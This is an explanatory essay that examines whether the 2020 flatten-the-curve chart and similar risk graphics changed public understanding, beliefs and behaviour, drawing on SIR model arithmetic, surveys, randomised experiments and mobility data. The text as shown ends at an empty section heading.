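# Do simple risk-communication graphics change public behaviour and beliefs?

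## What is the flatten-the-curve chart, and what would it mean for it to work?

A flatten-the-curve chart sketches one epidemic under two conditions. The first curve climbs steeply to a high peak and shows an outbreak that nobody tries to slow. The second starts later, stays low and lasts longer, and shows the same outbreak when people reduce their contacts. Many versions add a horizontal line for the number of patients hospitals can treat. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the sketch became one of the most widely seen explanatory pictures in public health. It is a risk graphic, meaning a picture, chart or symbol made to tell the public about a danger or about what reduces it. Other examples are hurricane maps and the warning pictures on cigarette packets.

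People who publish risk graphics usually want the public to understand a danger, take it seriously, believe that some action helps against it, and take that action. A graphic may achieve one of these without the others. The flatten-the-curve chart is a useful first case because the mathematics behind it is simple enough to check, and because many commentators inferred from its fame that it was very effective.

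### From planning document to slogan

The chart comes from *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised states and cities on how to get through the first months of an influenza pandemic without a vaccine. CDC recommended starting early and combining several partly effective measures: isolating the sick, asking their households to stay at home, closing schools and reducing contact at work. The measures had three goals: to delay the peak, which would buy time for a vaccine, to lower the peak, and to reduce the total number of cases and therefore deaths. The figure showed all three goals as numbered labels, and the label for lowering the peak mentioned hospitals.

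CDC relied on mathematical models and on early analyses of American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic, a subject the historian and paediatrician Howard Markel worked on (University of Michigan, *The idea to 'flatten the curve'*, 2020). The agency was careful about how far this evidence went. Boumans's history of the chart, *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* (2021), quotes a passage of the guidance that calls the benefit of combined measures a hypothesis that "remains unproven", but the chart's two smooth curves do not show that uncertainty.

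Nobody seems to know who drew the figure. Mark Wilson of the magazine Fast Company asked at CDC and found no one who remembered, according to the extract in Pixel Envy's *The Story Behind the Coronavirus ‘Flatten the Curve’ Chart*. When CDC revised its guidance in 2017, it removed the numbers from the figure but kept the three goals in words, including reducing overall cases.

That third goal disappeared from the chart at the end of February 2020. Rosamund Pearce, a data visualisation journalist, redrew the chart for The Economist's *Covid-19 is now in 50 countries, and things will get worse*, which ran in print under the headline "Flattening the curve". Boumans reports that she kept the shapes as close to CDC's as she could because she worried that readers would take a diagram of a concept for a precise forecast. But Hamilton (2021) points out in *‘Flatten the curve’ was everywhere, but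 it didn’t change people’s pandemic attitudes* that her labels covered the delay and the lower peak and left out the fall in total infections. The article's text still said that the total "can be lower", so only people who saw the chart without the article missed this point, and they were soon most of the online audience.

Drew Harris, a population health researcher in Philadelphia, then adapted the Economist's chart for Twitter and added a dotted line for the capacity of the health care system. The CDC had already written in 2007, beside its figure, about matching the number of patients to the care available, but the line gave viewers a threshold that showed why the height of the peak mattered. In NPR Illinois' *Flattening A Pandemic's Curve*, Harris compared the health care system to a subway car at rush hour, which cannot take everyone waiting on the platform at once. He also wrote that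 control measures "may only delay cases, not prevent" them, as quoted in the University of Miami IDSC's *Why the Flatten-the-Curve Chart Worked*. Others were less tentative, including CORDIS's *Why has ‘flatten the curve’ become the public health mantra*, an article from the European Commission's research information service, which said that a flatter curve assumes the same number of infections in the end, over a longer period.

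By 11 March journalists were calling the phrase a mantra among health professionals, as KFF Health News' *Flatten the curve* shows. Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, holds a version that the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles and the comic artist Toby Morris published on 9 March. Unlike earlier versions, theirs showed what an individual could do to slow the virus. People shared it millions of times, and Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern held up a printed copy at a press conference. Instagram users shared the hashtag #FlattenTheCurve more than a million times, Hamilton reports, and by that summer about three in four American adults said they had seen the chart.

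### What the two curves mean in numbers

The standard model of an epidemic shows how much the missing label matters. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published it in 1927, and Boumans traces the familiar curve to their paper. The SIR model sorts a population into susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and removed people, who have recovered or died. Let *s* and *i* be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected. New infections depend on meetings between these two groups, and infected people recover or die at a constant rate:

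ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

Here β measures how readily the disease passes from person to person, and γ how quickly people stop being infectious. The ratio R = β/γ is the reproduction number: how many others one case infects, on average, while everybody else is still susceptible. (Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value before anyone takes precautions.)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs). At the start almost everyone is susceptible and almost no one is infected, and integrating from that point gives

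i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R

Infections stop growing when each case infects just one other person, which happens at s = 1/R. Putting that value into the expression gives the largest share of people who have the infection at the same time:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

The outbreak is over when *i* returns to zero. If *z* is the share of the population that has caught the disease by then, s = 1 − z, and the expression becomes

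z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but anyone with a calculator can solve it by guessing a value for *z*, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with each result until the value stops changing.

The Economist cited an estimated R of 2 to 2.5 for COVID-19 in Wuhan. With R = 2.5, ln R is 0.916, so the peak is 1 − 1.916/2.5, or about 23% of the population, and the final share is 89%. If protective measures cut R to 1.5 and people keep to them until the outbreak ends, the peak falls to about 6% and the final share to 58%.

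| Course of the outbreak | Infected at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, R = 2.5 | 23% | 89% |
| Measures throughout, R = 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| R = 1.5 until 5% have caught the disease, then 2.5 | 22% | 89% |

In a city of a million people, the measures in the second row prevent roughly 310,000 residents from ever being infected. At R = 2.5, infections keep growing until 60% of people have caught the disease, when the average case meets too few susceptible people to replace itself. (The general threshold is 1 − 1/R, which CDC gives in its guidance.) At that point 23% of the population is still infectious and goes on infecting others, so the total ends well above 60%. At R = 1.5, growth stops once a third of people have had the disease, and far fewer are infectious when it does. Early growth is also slower, in proportion to R − 1, so cases take three times as long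 to double. All of CDC's goals therefore follow from the same reduction in R, and a chart that shows the delay and the lower peak but keeps the total fixed does not describe this model.

The last row of the table shows the one case in which the total number of infections barely changes. If people abandon the measures after only 5% of them have caught the disease, the outbreak resumes and reaches almost the same peak and total as it would have without the measures, only later. Harris's "may only delay" was therefore a fair warning about short measures. But the unqualified statement that totals stay the same was wrong as a general rule, and it understated the measures' benefit to anyone wondering whether staying at home would prevent them from getting ill or only delay it.

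The percentages depend on the strong assumptions that everyone is equally susceptible and mixes at random, recovery gives lasting immunity, the population is closed, and R changes only when the example changes it. Real outbreaks usually infect fewer people than the formula gives, because people's contacts are uneven and they grow cautious when others fall ill. For a reproduction number around 2 to 2.5, the Economist reported academic estimates that 25% to 70% of the world's population would be infected, whereas the equation gives 80% to 89%. The direction of the result is much more reliable than the exact figures. The peak formula also differs slightly from the drawing, because it gives the number of people who have the infection on the same day, which is the number that matters for beds, whereas the vertical axis of CDC's 2017 figure shows daily cases.

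Critics also objected to the curve's shape. *More Reason to Flatten the COVID-19 Curve* (Meader, 2020) reports that the ecologist Chris Moore complained that the popular charts were too symmetrical and left out the fall in total infections. He said a proper epidemic curve rises fast and declines slowly, like a fire that burns quickly and then smoulders. Boumans objects that the curve in the SIR model comes down because the disease runs out of susceptible people, but in 2020 only a small part of the population had caught COVID-19. Cases fell because laws and habits changed, and could rise again if these changed again. He argues that the smooth hump made a political outcome look natural, and may have encouraged politicians to expect a wave that would subside on its own. That March, three academics at the University of Pennsylvania (2020) told New York Times readers to imagine a roller coaster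 instead.

The sketch also has no curve for stopping an outbreak early. If measures push R below 1, infections fall from the start, and most people are never exposed to the virus. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's officials concluded within weeks that they might still be able to achieve this. On 23 March, Ardern announced a four-week lockdown. A viewer who assumed the two curves covered every possibility would not have guessed that this option existed.

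### From seeing a chart to acting on it

Commentators were quick to explain the chart's success. IEEE ProComm (2020), a society for professional communication among engineers, wrote in May that no other COVID-19 message had been as effective. FlowingData's *Why flatten the curve chart worked* (2020) quotes the journalist Abigail Weinberg, who called the chart "a work of the imagination" and thought its force came from its position between art and science. Sentell, Vamos and Okan (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Health Literacy Research Around the World*, described the graphics as simple to understand. Helen Kennedy was more cautious, writing on a London School of Economics blog that the charts' power to influence the public was still little understood. Her caution is the better starting point, because wide sharing is good evidence that people noticed a graphic and liked it enough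 to pass it on, but it doesn't show whether the graphic changed their beliefs or behaviour.

Changing behaviour by informing people with a graphic takes roughly these steps. Someone sees the graphic, understands it and believes it. The new belief raises their estimate of the danger, or of what can be done about it. They form an intention to act and later carry it out. Each step is a separate outcome, which researchers measure with a different question.

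| Outcome | Meaning | A question or measure for the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The person has seen the graphic | "Have you seen this chart before?" |
| Understanding | The person can say what it shows | "Which curve has the higher peak, and why?" |
| Belief | The person accepts it as true | "Would distancing lower the peak here?" |
| Risk perception | How likely and how serious the person judges the harm to be | "How likely are you to catch the virus this year?" |
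| Self-efficacy | Belief that one can carry out the recommended action | "Could you avoid gatherings for a month?" |
| Response efficacy | Belief that the action reduces the danger if one carries it out | "Does avoiding gatherings slow the spread?" |
| Perceived controllability | Belief that society can bring the threat under control | "Can this country control the outbreak?" |
| Intention | What the person plans to do | "Will you avoid gatherings next week?" |
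| Behaviour | What the person does | Attendance counts, phone location data |

The three beliefs about control are easy to confuse, but a person can hold one strongly and another weakly. A retired woman with a garden may feel quite able to stay at home and accept that doing so slows the virus, yet still expect the country to fail to control it because her neighbours will go out. Her self-efficacy and response efficacy are high, but her perceived controllability is low. A nurse who cannot work from home may show the reverse pattern.

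Losses compound from step to step. If four people in five got through each of six steps, about a quarter of the audience would reach the end (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The loss at the last step is called the intention–behaviour gap, which is the difference between what people say they will do and what they then do. It can arise because people forget or because their employer calls them in to work.

Two theories from health psychology describe the middle of this sequence. In protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, people facing a danger appraise both the threat and their ability to cope with it. In the threat appraisal, they weigh how severe the harm is and how vulnerable they are to it against the rewards of carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, they weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of acting. They are most motivated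 to protect themselves when both appraisals are high. In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992, people appraise the threat first and ignore the message if the threat seems small. If it seems serious, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger. If not, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting whoever raised it, so a frightening message without a workable remedy can backfire.

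The flatten-the-curve chart fits these theories only partly. The tall curve above the hospital line conveys a severe threat to society, but not the viewer's own chance of falling ill. The gap between the curves represents the claimed response efficacy of a whole population acting together, while one person's decision to stay at home changes the curve too little to draw. The plain chart does not address self-efficacy, which the actions added by Wiles and Morris help to address. *Perceived Effectiveness of COVID-19 Preventive Practices and Behavioral Intention*, a paper on a survey of American adults, recommends addressing both what a behaviour achieves and people's confidence that they can carry it out.

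A graphic might also work without persuading people in this step-by-step way. Boumans notes that political leaders around the world used the phrase "flatten the curve" to justify social distancing measures. If the chart helped a minister to close schools, or made the public more willing to accept the closures, then behaviour changed because of an order rather than individual conviction. This route is plausible but very hard to test, because researchers can't observe what would have happened in March 2020 without the chart.

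### What different studies can establish

In *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 668 graphics that news media, governments and others published for the public between January and July 2020. They sorted the graphics by maker, data, message and form, and left the effect on audiences to future research. Studies of effects use several designs, which support quite different conclusions.

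Researchers can ask people whether they have seen a chart and what they believe, then look for a correlation. If those who remember the chart are keener on distancing, the chart may have persuaded them, or people already worried about the virus may have read more news and so come across it, or taken more notice when they did. Adjusting for age, education and politics helps only with the differences the researchers measured. A missing correlation is ambiguous too, because if nearly everyone has seen the chart or heard its message from other people, the comparison group has had most of the same treatment. Hamilton reports that Nan Li, who led a survey on the chart in the summer of 2020, made this point about her own data, noting that the message and the distancing measures were everywhere by then and that cases were surging.

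*A pre- and post-intervention study testing the effect of exposure* tested wordless animations about COVID-19 precautions by questioning the same adults in Guatemala before and after they watched. People's confidence that they could keep their distance, and their intention to do so, rose more than their belief that distancing works. For handwashing, all the changes were very small. Because these outcomes can change by different amounts, they should be measured separately. But a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of answering the same questions several times or guessing what the researcher hopes to hear.

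Random assignment deals with the first of these problems and with the self-selection that troubles surveys. The researcher assigns people at random to see the chart or something else, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and a reliable difference afterwards is an effect of what they saw. If the comparison group sees a blank page, the experiment tests the whole message. To test the picture itself, researchers need to give the comparison group the same content as text. Most of these experiments take place online, with participants who are paid to pay attention, and end with a question about intentions a few minutes later. They can show that a graphic is able to shift a belief, but they rarely show that the shift lasts a week or leads anyone to stay at home.

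Researchers often report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of 0.2 is usually called small. It means that a randomly chosen person who saw the graphic scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the graphic had no effect. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. When a smaller study detects no effect, it has often ruled out only large effects.

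A field trial uses random assignment in ordinary life. A health service might post a leaflet with a graphic to some households and a leaflet without it to others, then count vaccinations in its own records. The result includes everyone who threw the leaflet away, so the effect is smaller than in a laboratory but a better guide to policy. Because people show things to their neighbours, researchers sometimes have to assign whole villages or clinics instead of individuals, and then need many of them. Field trials also tend to test packages, such as a picture with a letter and a reminder, and researchers cannot isolate the picture's effect unless another group receives the same package without it. A clean trial of the flatten-the-curve chart would have been hard to run in March 2020 because the chart was spreading so widely that many people in the comparison group would have seen it anyway.

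## Did the flatten-the-curve chart change what people believed or planned to do?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to see the flatten-the-curve chart or not, then compared their beliefs or plans. The most direct evidence is a survey by Nan Li and Amanda Molder, communication researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in *Can scientists use simple infographics to convince?* (2021). Respondents who had seen the chart were no more inclined to keep their distance than those who had not, and no more confident that society could control the pandemic. Li and Molder had predicted that such a simple chart would help people understand the benefits of social distancing.

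### The Wisconsin survey

Li and Molder surveyed a representative sample of 500 American adults in July and August 2020. They asked whether respondents had ever seen the chart, how effective they thought social distancing was, how likely they were to practise it, and how controllable they thought the pandemic was. They also asked how much respondents trusted medical professionals, other scientists and the CDC.

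Hamilton reports in the university's account of the work that 74% had seen the chart. More than 70% said they were very likely to practise distancing, but only about 40% thought such measures could bring the pandemic under control. Neither answer was correlated with having seen the chart. *Can the ‘flatten the curve’ infographic change social distancing behavior?*, a second account from the UW–Madison Department of Life Sciences Communication, dates the research to the fall of 2020 and puts awareness at more than three-quarters. But it also quotes Li saying they collected the data five months into the pandemic, which fits the summer dates better.

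Other characteristics predicted people's answers. According to the department, older people and non-white people were more likely to think distancing effective and more willing to do it. Liberal Democrats scored higher than conservative Republicans on effectiveness, controllability and willingness. People with high trust in doctors, scientists and CDC were more willing to distance. People who had had COVID-19, or thought they had, were more hopeful about both distancing and control. These are also correlations, but they show that the questions could detect differences between groups, so a faulty questionnaire is unlikely to explain the null result for the chart.

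### How much does the null result rule out?

Hamilton's figures imply that about 370 respondents had seen the chart and 130 had not. For two groups of these sizes, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is

d = 2.8 × √(1/370 + 1/130) ≈ 0.29

The 2.8 is 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, plus 0.84, the margin needed for 80% power. Because the groups are uneven, these 500 people give about the same statistical power as 385 people divided equally. The table shows the chance of detecting other differences, and the equivalent gap in the share of people who answer "very likely" when that share is around 70%.

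| True difference (d) | Gap in "very likely" answers | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 percentage points | 17% |
| 0.2 | 9 points | 50% |
| 0.29 | 13 points | about 80% |
| 0.4 | 18 points | 98% |

The survey is decent evidence against a large lasting difference but provides little evidence about a small one, which could still matter. The United States had about 258 million adults in 2020. If the chart had moved only 3 in every 100 of those who saw it into the "very likely" group, that would be more than five million people. A survey of this size would detect a difference that small about one time in ten.

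The survey was even less sensitive because, as Li noted, the message was everywhere. Sentell and colleagues wrote as early as April 2020 that it had reached mainstream consciousness. Suppose that hearing the message from any source raises intentions by d = 0.3, and that half of the people who never saw the chart got the same message from a governor or a neighbour. The difference between people who saw the chart and people who didn't would then be only 0.15, which the survey had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting. People who forgot that they had seen the chart, or who wrongly thought they had, would reduce the difference further.

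The chart had little room to raise intentions, because over 70% of respondents already gave the top answer. That doesn't explain the result for beliefs about controllability, since about 60% of respondents did not think the pandemic could be brought under control, and the chart could have persuaded many of them. Timing is a better explanation for that result. Cases were surging when Li and Molder ran their survey, and someone who had found the low curve convincing in March had since watched the country fail to follow it. The survey can't show whether the chart never raised hopes or its effect had worn off by August.

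Self-selection could have pushed the result either way. If worried people who follow the news were more likely to see the chart, it would look more effective than it was, so finding no difference would be evidence against an effect. But if the chart mainly reached younger people on social media, who were less keen on distancing to begin with, the comparison could have hidden a real effect.

Li herself asked readers to "not underestimate how effective the chart was based on this finding alone", and the arithmetic supports her. Her own reason is weaker. She called the chart's popularity strong evidence of how important the message was, but people also share things they think are wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a line chart from the television channel CNBC that seemed to show a recovered job market. It went viral on Twitter, where many users called it misleading and proposed better designs,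 so the number of shares is not a reliable measure of a chart's success.

### The finding on trust

Li and Molder did find one difference between the groups. People who trusted scientists more tended to believe more strongly that the pandemic was controllable, but this relationship was weaker among those who had seen the chart.

According to Hamilton, Li thinks the chart gave people the knowledge to judge distancing for themselves, so they did not need to rely as much on experts. This is plausible because someone who can see why fewer contacts produce a lower peak has a reason to believe in distancing that does not depend on who recommends it. Research on risk perception has also found that people rely on trust most when they know little about a hazard.

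However, that research equally suggests another explanation. People who had seen the chart may have already known more about epidemics, because they were better educated or read more news, and so would have relied less on trust even if they had not seen it. The summer surge offers a third explanation. By July, scientists were saying that the outbreak was getting worse, so trusting them may have made well-informed people less hopeful. This would flatten the line among people who followed the news, who were also the most likely to have seen the chart.

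The two groups did not differ noticeably in their average belief in control. If they also had similar levels of trust, the flatter line must cross the steeper one somewhere in the middle. If the chart caused this pattern, it would then have made distrustful people more hopeful about control and trusting people less hopeful. A health agency would want the first effect, but the second is hard to derive from Li's explanation.

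The finding may also be due to chance. A difference between two slopes is about as hard to detect as a difference between two averages. For a sample this size to have a good chance of detecting one, the correlation between trust and belief in control would have to be about 0.4 in one group and about 0.1 in the other. Small studies that do find such a difference tend to overestimate it. The finding needs to be replicated in a study that randomly assigns who sees the chart.

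Even if the chart reduces people's reliance on trust, it isn't clear that their behaviour would change. Surveys often find that people who trust scientists distance more. *Who is (not) complying with the U.S. social distancing directive and why?* found this link both in people's own reports and in a virtual test of distancing behaviour. But *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 1,700 people to have their trust raised or lowered. The groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart in trust (d = 0.49) but almost identical in their intention to keep their distance (d = 0.03). A brief manipulation differs from years of trusting or distrusting scientists, but the result suggests that at least part of the usual correlation comes from something else, such as politics.

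### A randomised test of the message without the chart

*Flattening the COVID-19 curve* (Muis, Sinatra and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on texts that included a different graphic from the flatten-the-curve chart. In April 2020, the researchers randomly assigned adults in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. Both texts began with the same 269 words on how many people might be infected or die, and on the risk that hospitals would run out of beds, staff and ventilators. They also listed the same precautions and ended with the same graphic, which showed projected deaths for different shares of the population infected. Because both texts included the graphic and the control group saw neither text nor graphic, the experiment cannot show what the graphic added.

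It is still useful here because the positive text put the chart's central comparison into words. That text described what would happen in the reader's country if people took full action, less action or no action, and asked readers to save lives by taking full action. The negative text left these scenarios out. Muis and colleagues measured participants' willingness straight after they read the text and asked the same people a week later what they had done. A total of 1,078 people answered both times.

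| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text | No text | Positive text compared with no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take hygiene and similar precautions (1–100) | 92.8 | 90.3 | 89.3 | d = 0.27 |
| Willing to distance and isolate (1–100) | 87.5 | 87.2 | 85.7 | d = 0.17 |
| Took precautions, a week later (% of the time) | 83.6 | 79.3 | 81.5 | d = 0.14 |
| Distanced and isolated, a week later (% of the time) | 94.4 | 94.6 | 93.3 | no reliable difference |
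| Risky acts in the past week, such as having visitors | 5.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 | d = 0.32 (fewer) |

The negative text did not reliably change any of these outcomes. It left readers more hopeless than the control group, and more hopeless people were less willing to act. This fits the theory that a frightening message must come with a workable remedy. But Muis and colleagues did not assign hopelessness at random, so they cannot show that it caused the reluctance.

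There are several reasons to treat the positive results with caution. The "actual" behaviour in the last three rows is what people reported from memory, and nobody asked what they had been doing before the experiment. The positive text was also longer (566 words against 342 in the Canadian versions), so its readers spent more time on the subject. In the American sample, the researchers removed 183 of 571 people for spending less than 20 seconds on the text. The control group had no text, so this rule could only remove people from the other two groups. If people who skim instructions are also careless about washing their hands, the rule makes both texts look more effective than they were. It matters less for the comparison between the two texts, in which the positive one still did better on willingness to take precautions (d = 0.20) and on precautions reported a week later (d = 0.28).

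A full page of argument raised the intention to distance by d = 0.17 among people who had read it minutes earlier. Even if a chart that people had glimpsed on their phones in March still had an effect that large in August, Li and Molder's Wisconsin survey would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting it.

Other experiments that year also point to small effects that varied with the audience. In *When behavioural science can make a difference in times of COVID-19*, Krpan, Makki and colleagues (2020) tested four behavioural interventions on 2,637 people in the UK and the US and asked about their behaviour a day later. Most people were already complying. An information-based intervention reduced outings among people who had recently started distancing, but the interventions tended to backfire among early adopters. Differences between subgroups are often unreliable, but this one suggests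 that a chart most people saw could change some people's behaviour and still show no average effect, because others had nothing left to change.

Some written messages could still change beliefs and intentions about distancing in the summer of 2020, when Li and Molder ran their survey. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* (2022) reports two randomised experiments from that summer, the second on a nationally representative sample of Americans. One of the effective messages described ignoring the rules as reckless instead of brave. A similar experiment could therefore have tested the flatten-the-curve chart at the time. The closest study may be *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020), but it tested graphs of case counts, which do not compare an epidemic with and without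 measures.

### What people did in March 2020

Phone location data avoid the problem of relying on self-reports. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used them to estimate how much of the fall in American shopping was due to legal orders. They tracked visits to 2.25 million businesses from 1 March to 16 May 2020, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work, but in counties with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered by a similarly modest amount.

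The 7 points may understate the effect of government orders. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is serious. If an order in one county also frightens people in the next, a comparison across the county line misses that part of its effect. Still, visits began to fall before the orders, and *Japan’s voluntary lockdown* cites several other American studies that found little difference between places with and without binding rules.

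So tens of millions of people changed their behaviour, largely by choice, in the same weeks that the chart was spreading. The chart's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Between the end of February, when The Economist's version appeared, and 19 March, when California issued the first statewide lockdown order, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, schools and offices closed, and Americans began to hear of deaths near where they lived. The chart also reached the whole country at about the same time, so there is no group of counties without it for comparison.

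Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and that customers moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones in the same line of business. This suggests that people were trying to avoid catching the virus themselves, whereas the popular versions of the chart emphasised protecting hospitals. The two motives can coexist, and choosing a quiet shop also protects other people. To isolate the chart's effect, researchers would need a case where one area saw it earlier than another for reasons unrelated to the outbreak, such as a regional newspaper printing it a week late for lack of space. No mobility study seems to have found such a case.

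## Did people understand what the curves showed?

People who misread a chart are unlikely to change their beliefs because of it. Poor understanding could help explain why people who had seen the flatten-the-curve chart answered the Wisconsin survey much like people who had not. Nobody seems to have tested how well the public could read the two-curve sketch, but researchers did test the skills needed to follow the case charts in the news, and many people lacked them. In an American experiment in December 2020, 44% of participants failed to match a graph of daily cases to the correct graph of total cases in any of their attempts.

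### Two curves that can be flat

If a town records 100 new cases a day for three days, its total rises from 100 to 200 to 300, so the curve of daily cases is flat while the curve of total cases rises. People who miss this make a stock–flow error, confusing a running total (the stock) with the rate at which it grows (the flow).

| New cases on days 1, 2 and 3 | Total so far | Shape of the total |
|---|---|---|
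| 100, 100, 100 | 100, 200, 300 | Climbs steadily |
| 100, 200, 300 | 100, 300, 600 | Climbs faster and faster |
| 100, 50, 0 | 100, 150, 150 | Climbs, then levels off |

"Flatten the curve" refers to two different goals. On a chart of daily cases, it means lowering the peak while people continue to catch the virus. A chart of total cases goes flat only when new infections stop, which is much harder to achieve and closer to what New Zealand attempted. News sites often showed both kinds of chart side by side, and people used the same phrase for both.

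The number of people ill at the same time, which matters for hospital beds, can be flat too. If the town has 100 new cases a day and each patient is ill for ten days, the number of people ill levels off at 1,000, because as many people then recover each day as fall ill. The total number of cases still grows by 100 a day.

Adkins (2023) warned that because of this ambiguity, people who believe the goal is a flat daily curve may stop taking precautions while total cases are still rising. The warning appears in *Visualizing a Pandemic*, her psychology dissertation at the University of Michigan; she also publishes as Madison Fansher. She called that belief about the goal false, which goes too far, because CDC's 2017 figure plotted daily cases and readers who wanted a low daily curve had understood it. They would be wrong, though, to think that a level daily curve means the virus has stopped spreading.

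### An eight-minute lesson

Adkins recruited 999 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 772. Failed attention checks account for only 32 of the other 227, and the return rates she reports imply a starting sample of 804, not 999. Each participant saw seven bar charts of daily cases in imaginary countries and, for each chart, chose the matching curve of total cases from four options.

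If people had guessed at random, about 13% would have got all seven wrong (0.75⁷). In fact 44% did, which suggests that many followed a rule that led them to the wrong answer. Most often they chose the total curve that looked most like the daily one, a shortcut psychologists call the correlation heuristic.

Adkins then randomly assigned people to one of two sets of short narrated videos. The first set, about eight minutes long, taught how daily cases add up. In one animation, the bars for each day's cases stacked to form the total. The narrator also used an analogy: someone who stops getting tattoos doesn't end up with fewer of them. Between the videos, participants answered questions, drew curves with the mouse and received feedback. The control group watched videos of about the same length on sampling and random assignment and answered the same number of questions, so the effort of watching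 and answering can't explain a difference between the groups.

The trained group did better than the control group immediately after the lesson, one to two weeks later and six to seven weeks later. Among people who got either everything or nothing right, training multiplied the odds of a perfect score by about six at first and by about three at the last test, after adjusting for scores before the lesson. The control group also relied less on the misleading shortcut over time. Everyone had learned how many of the first seven questions they got right, and Adkins paid 20 cents for each correct answer on the next test, so some people may have started to think harder.

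The trained group also did better on questions about visitors to a theme park, games won by a chess player and weight lost on a diet, so they hadn't just memorised the answers about COVID-19. But the groups did not reliably differ on a question that used real American case data without identifying it, which is disappointing because that question was the closest to what people saw in the news. People with a better working memory gained most from the lesson, perhaps because they had to follow the narrator and the animation at the same time and could not pause or rewind.

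The lesson wrongly taught that steadily rising daily cases make the total grow exponentially. If daily cases are 100, 200, 300 and 400, the totals are 100, 300, 600 and 1,000. The total triples, then doubles, then grows by two-thirds, whereas exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor each day. The error probably had little effect on the test results, because people only had to recognise the shape of a curve, but it could confuse them about how an epidemic spreads.

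### From the lesson to attitudes and behaviour

Adkins also asked participants how important social distancing was in each imaginary country. Before the lesson, both groups gave average ratings of about 75 out of 100. Afterwards, the trained group's ratings were slightly higher than the control group's, by about 2 points at first, 4 points after one to two weeks and 3 points after six to seven weeks. The trained group also recommended slightly stricter policies, by 2 to 4 points, and that difference lasted for weeks too.

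It is less clear that better understanding caused the higher ratings for distancing. The trained group heard in the video's introduction that flattening the curve of active cases relieves hospitals and helps people get treatment, which is also the argument behind the flatten-the-curve chart. The control group did not hear this. The trained group may have rated distancing higher because of this argument, because they had learned to add up cases, or both. Participants also gave their ratings about fictional countries, next to the graphs they had just practised on.

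In a final session 11 to 12 weeks after the lesson, Adkins found no reliable difference between the groups in mask wearing, success at distancing, intention to get vaccinated or views on how important distancing was in the United States. The trained group's answers were slightly more favourable on all four questions. Only 222 people remained, 125 in one group and 97 in the other, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences above about d = 0.38. It could have missed a modest effect on behaviour, which was also self-reported.

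The people who stayed to the end had also scored 23 percentage points higher on the test right after the videos than those who dropped out. Adkins argues that this does not affect her conclusions because she compared the trained and control groups only within each session. However, the lesson raised scores on that test. If people who scored well were more likely to return, the lesson may have influenced who came back, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike. In the last session, 32% of the trained group and 26% of the control group took part. Up to the seventh week, the two groups had returned at almost equal rates, which makes the earlier results more trustworthy.

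### Why doubling is hard to imagine

The tall curve on the flatten-the-curve chart starts with exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by the same percentage in each period. People tend to underestimate such growth because they expect it to continue in a straight line. Researchers call this exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, reports that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

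Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, used an example that shows how large the error can be. A country has 974 cases, and the number doubles every three days. After thirty days it has doubled ten times, so almost a million people have been infected (974 × 2¹⁰ = 997,376). Someone who assumes that every three days will add another 974 cases, as the first three did, expects 10,714.

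If distancing lengthens the doubling time to eight days, cases double only 3.75 times in thirty days, and the country has about 13,000 cases. The measures have prevented about 985,000 infections and delayed the millionth case by about 50 days. Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, to estimate one of these two benefits without a calculator. They randomly assigned the students to read about growth as either a daily percentage or a doubling time.

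| How the question described the change | Median estimate of cases avoided (correct: about 985,000) | Median estimate of days gained (correct: about 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls from 26% to 9% a day | 8,600 | 60 |
| Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days | 82,000 | 50 |

Doubling times helped, but 87% of the students who read about them still underestimated the number of cases avoided. Students did much better when asked about the time gained, although over a third still underestimated it. CDC's original argument was mostly about numbers of people, and only the delay of the peak was about time. The experiment suggests that the public could grasp the delay more easily than the numbers when given a verbal description, but it did not include a picture.

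### Tables against graphs

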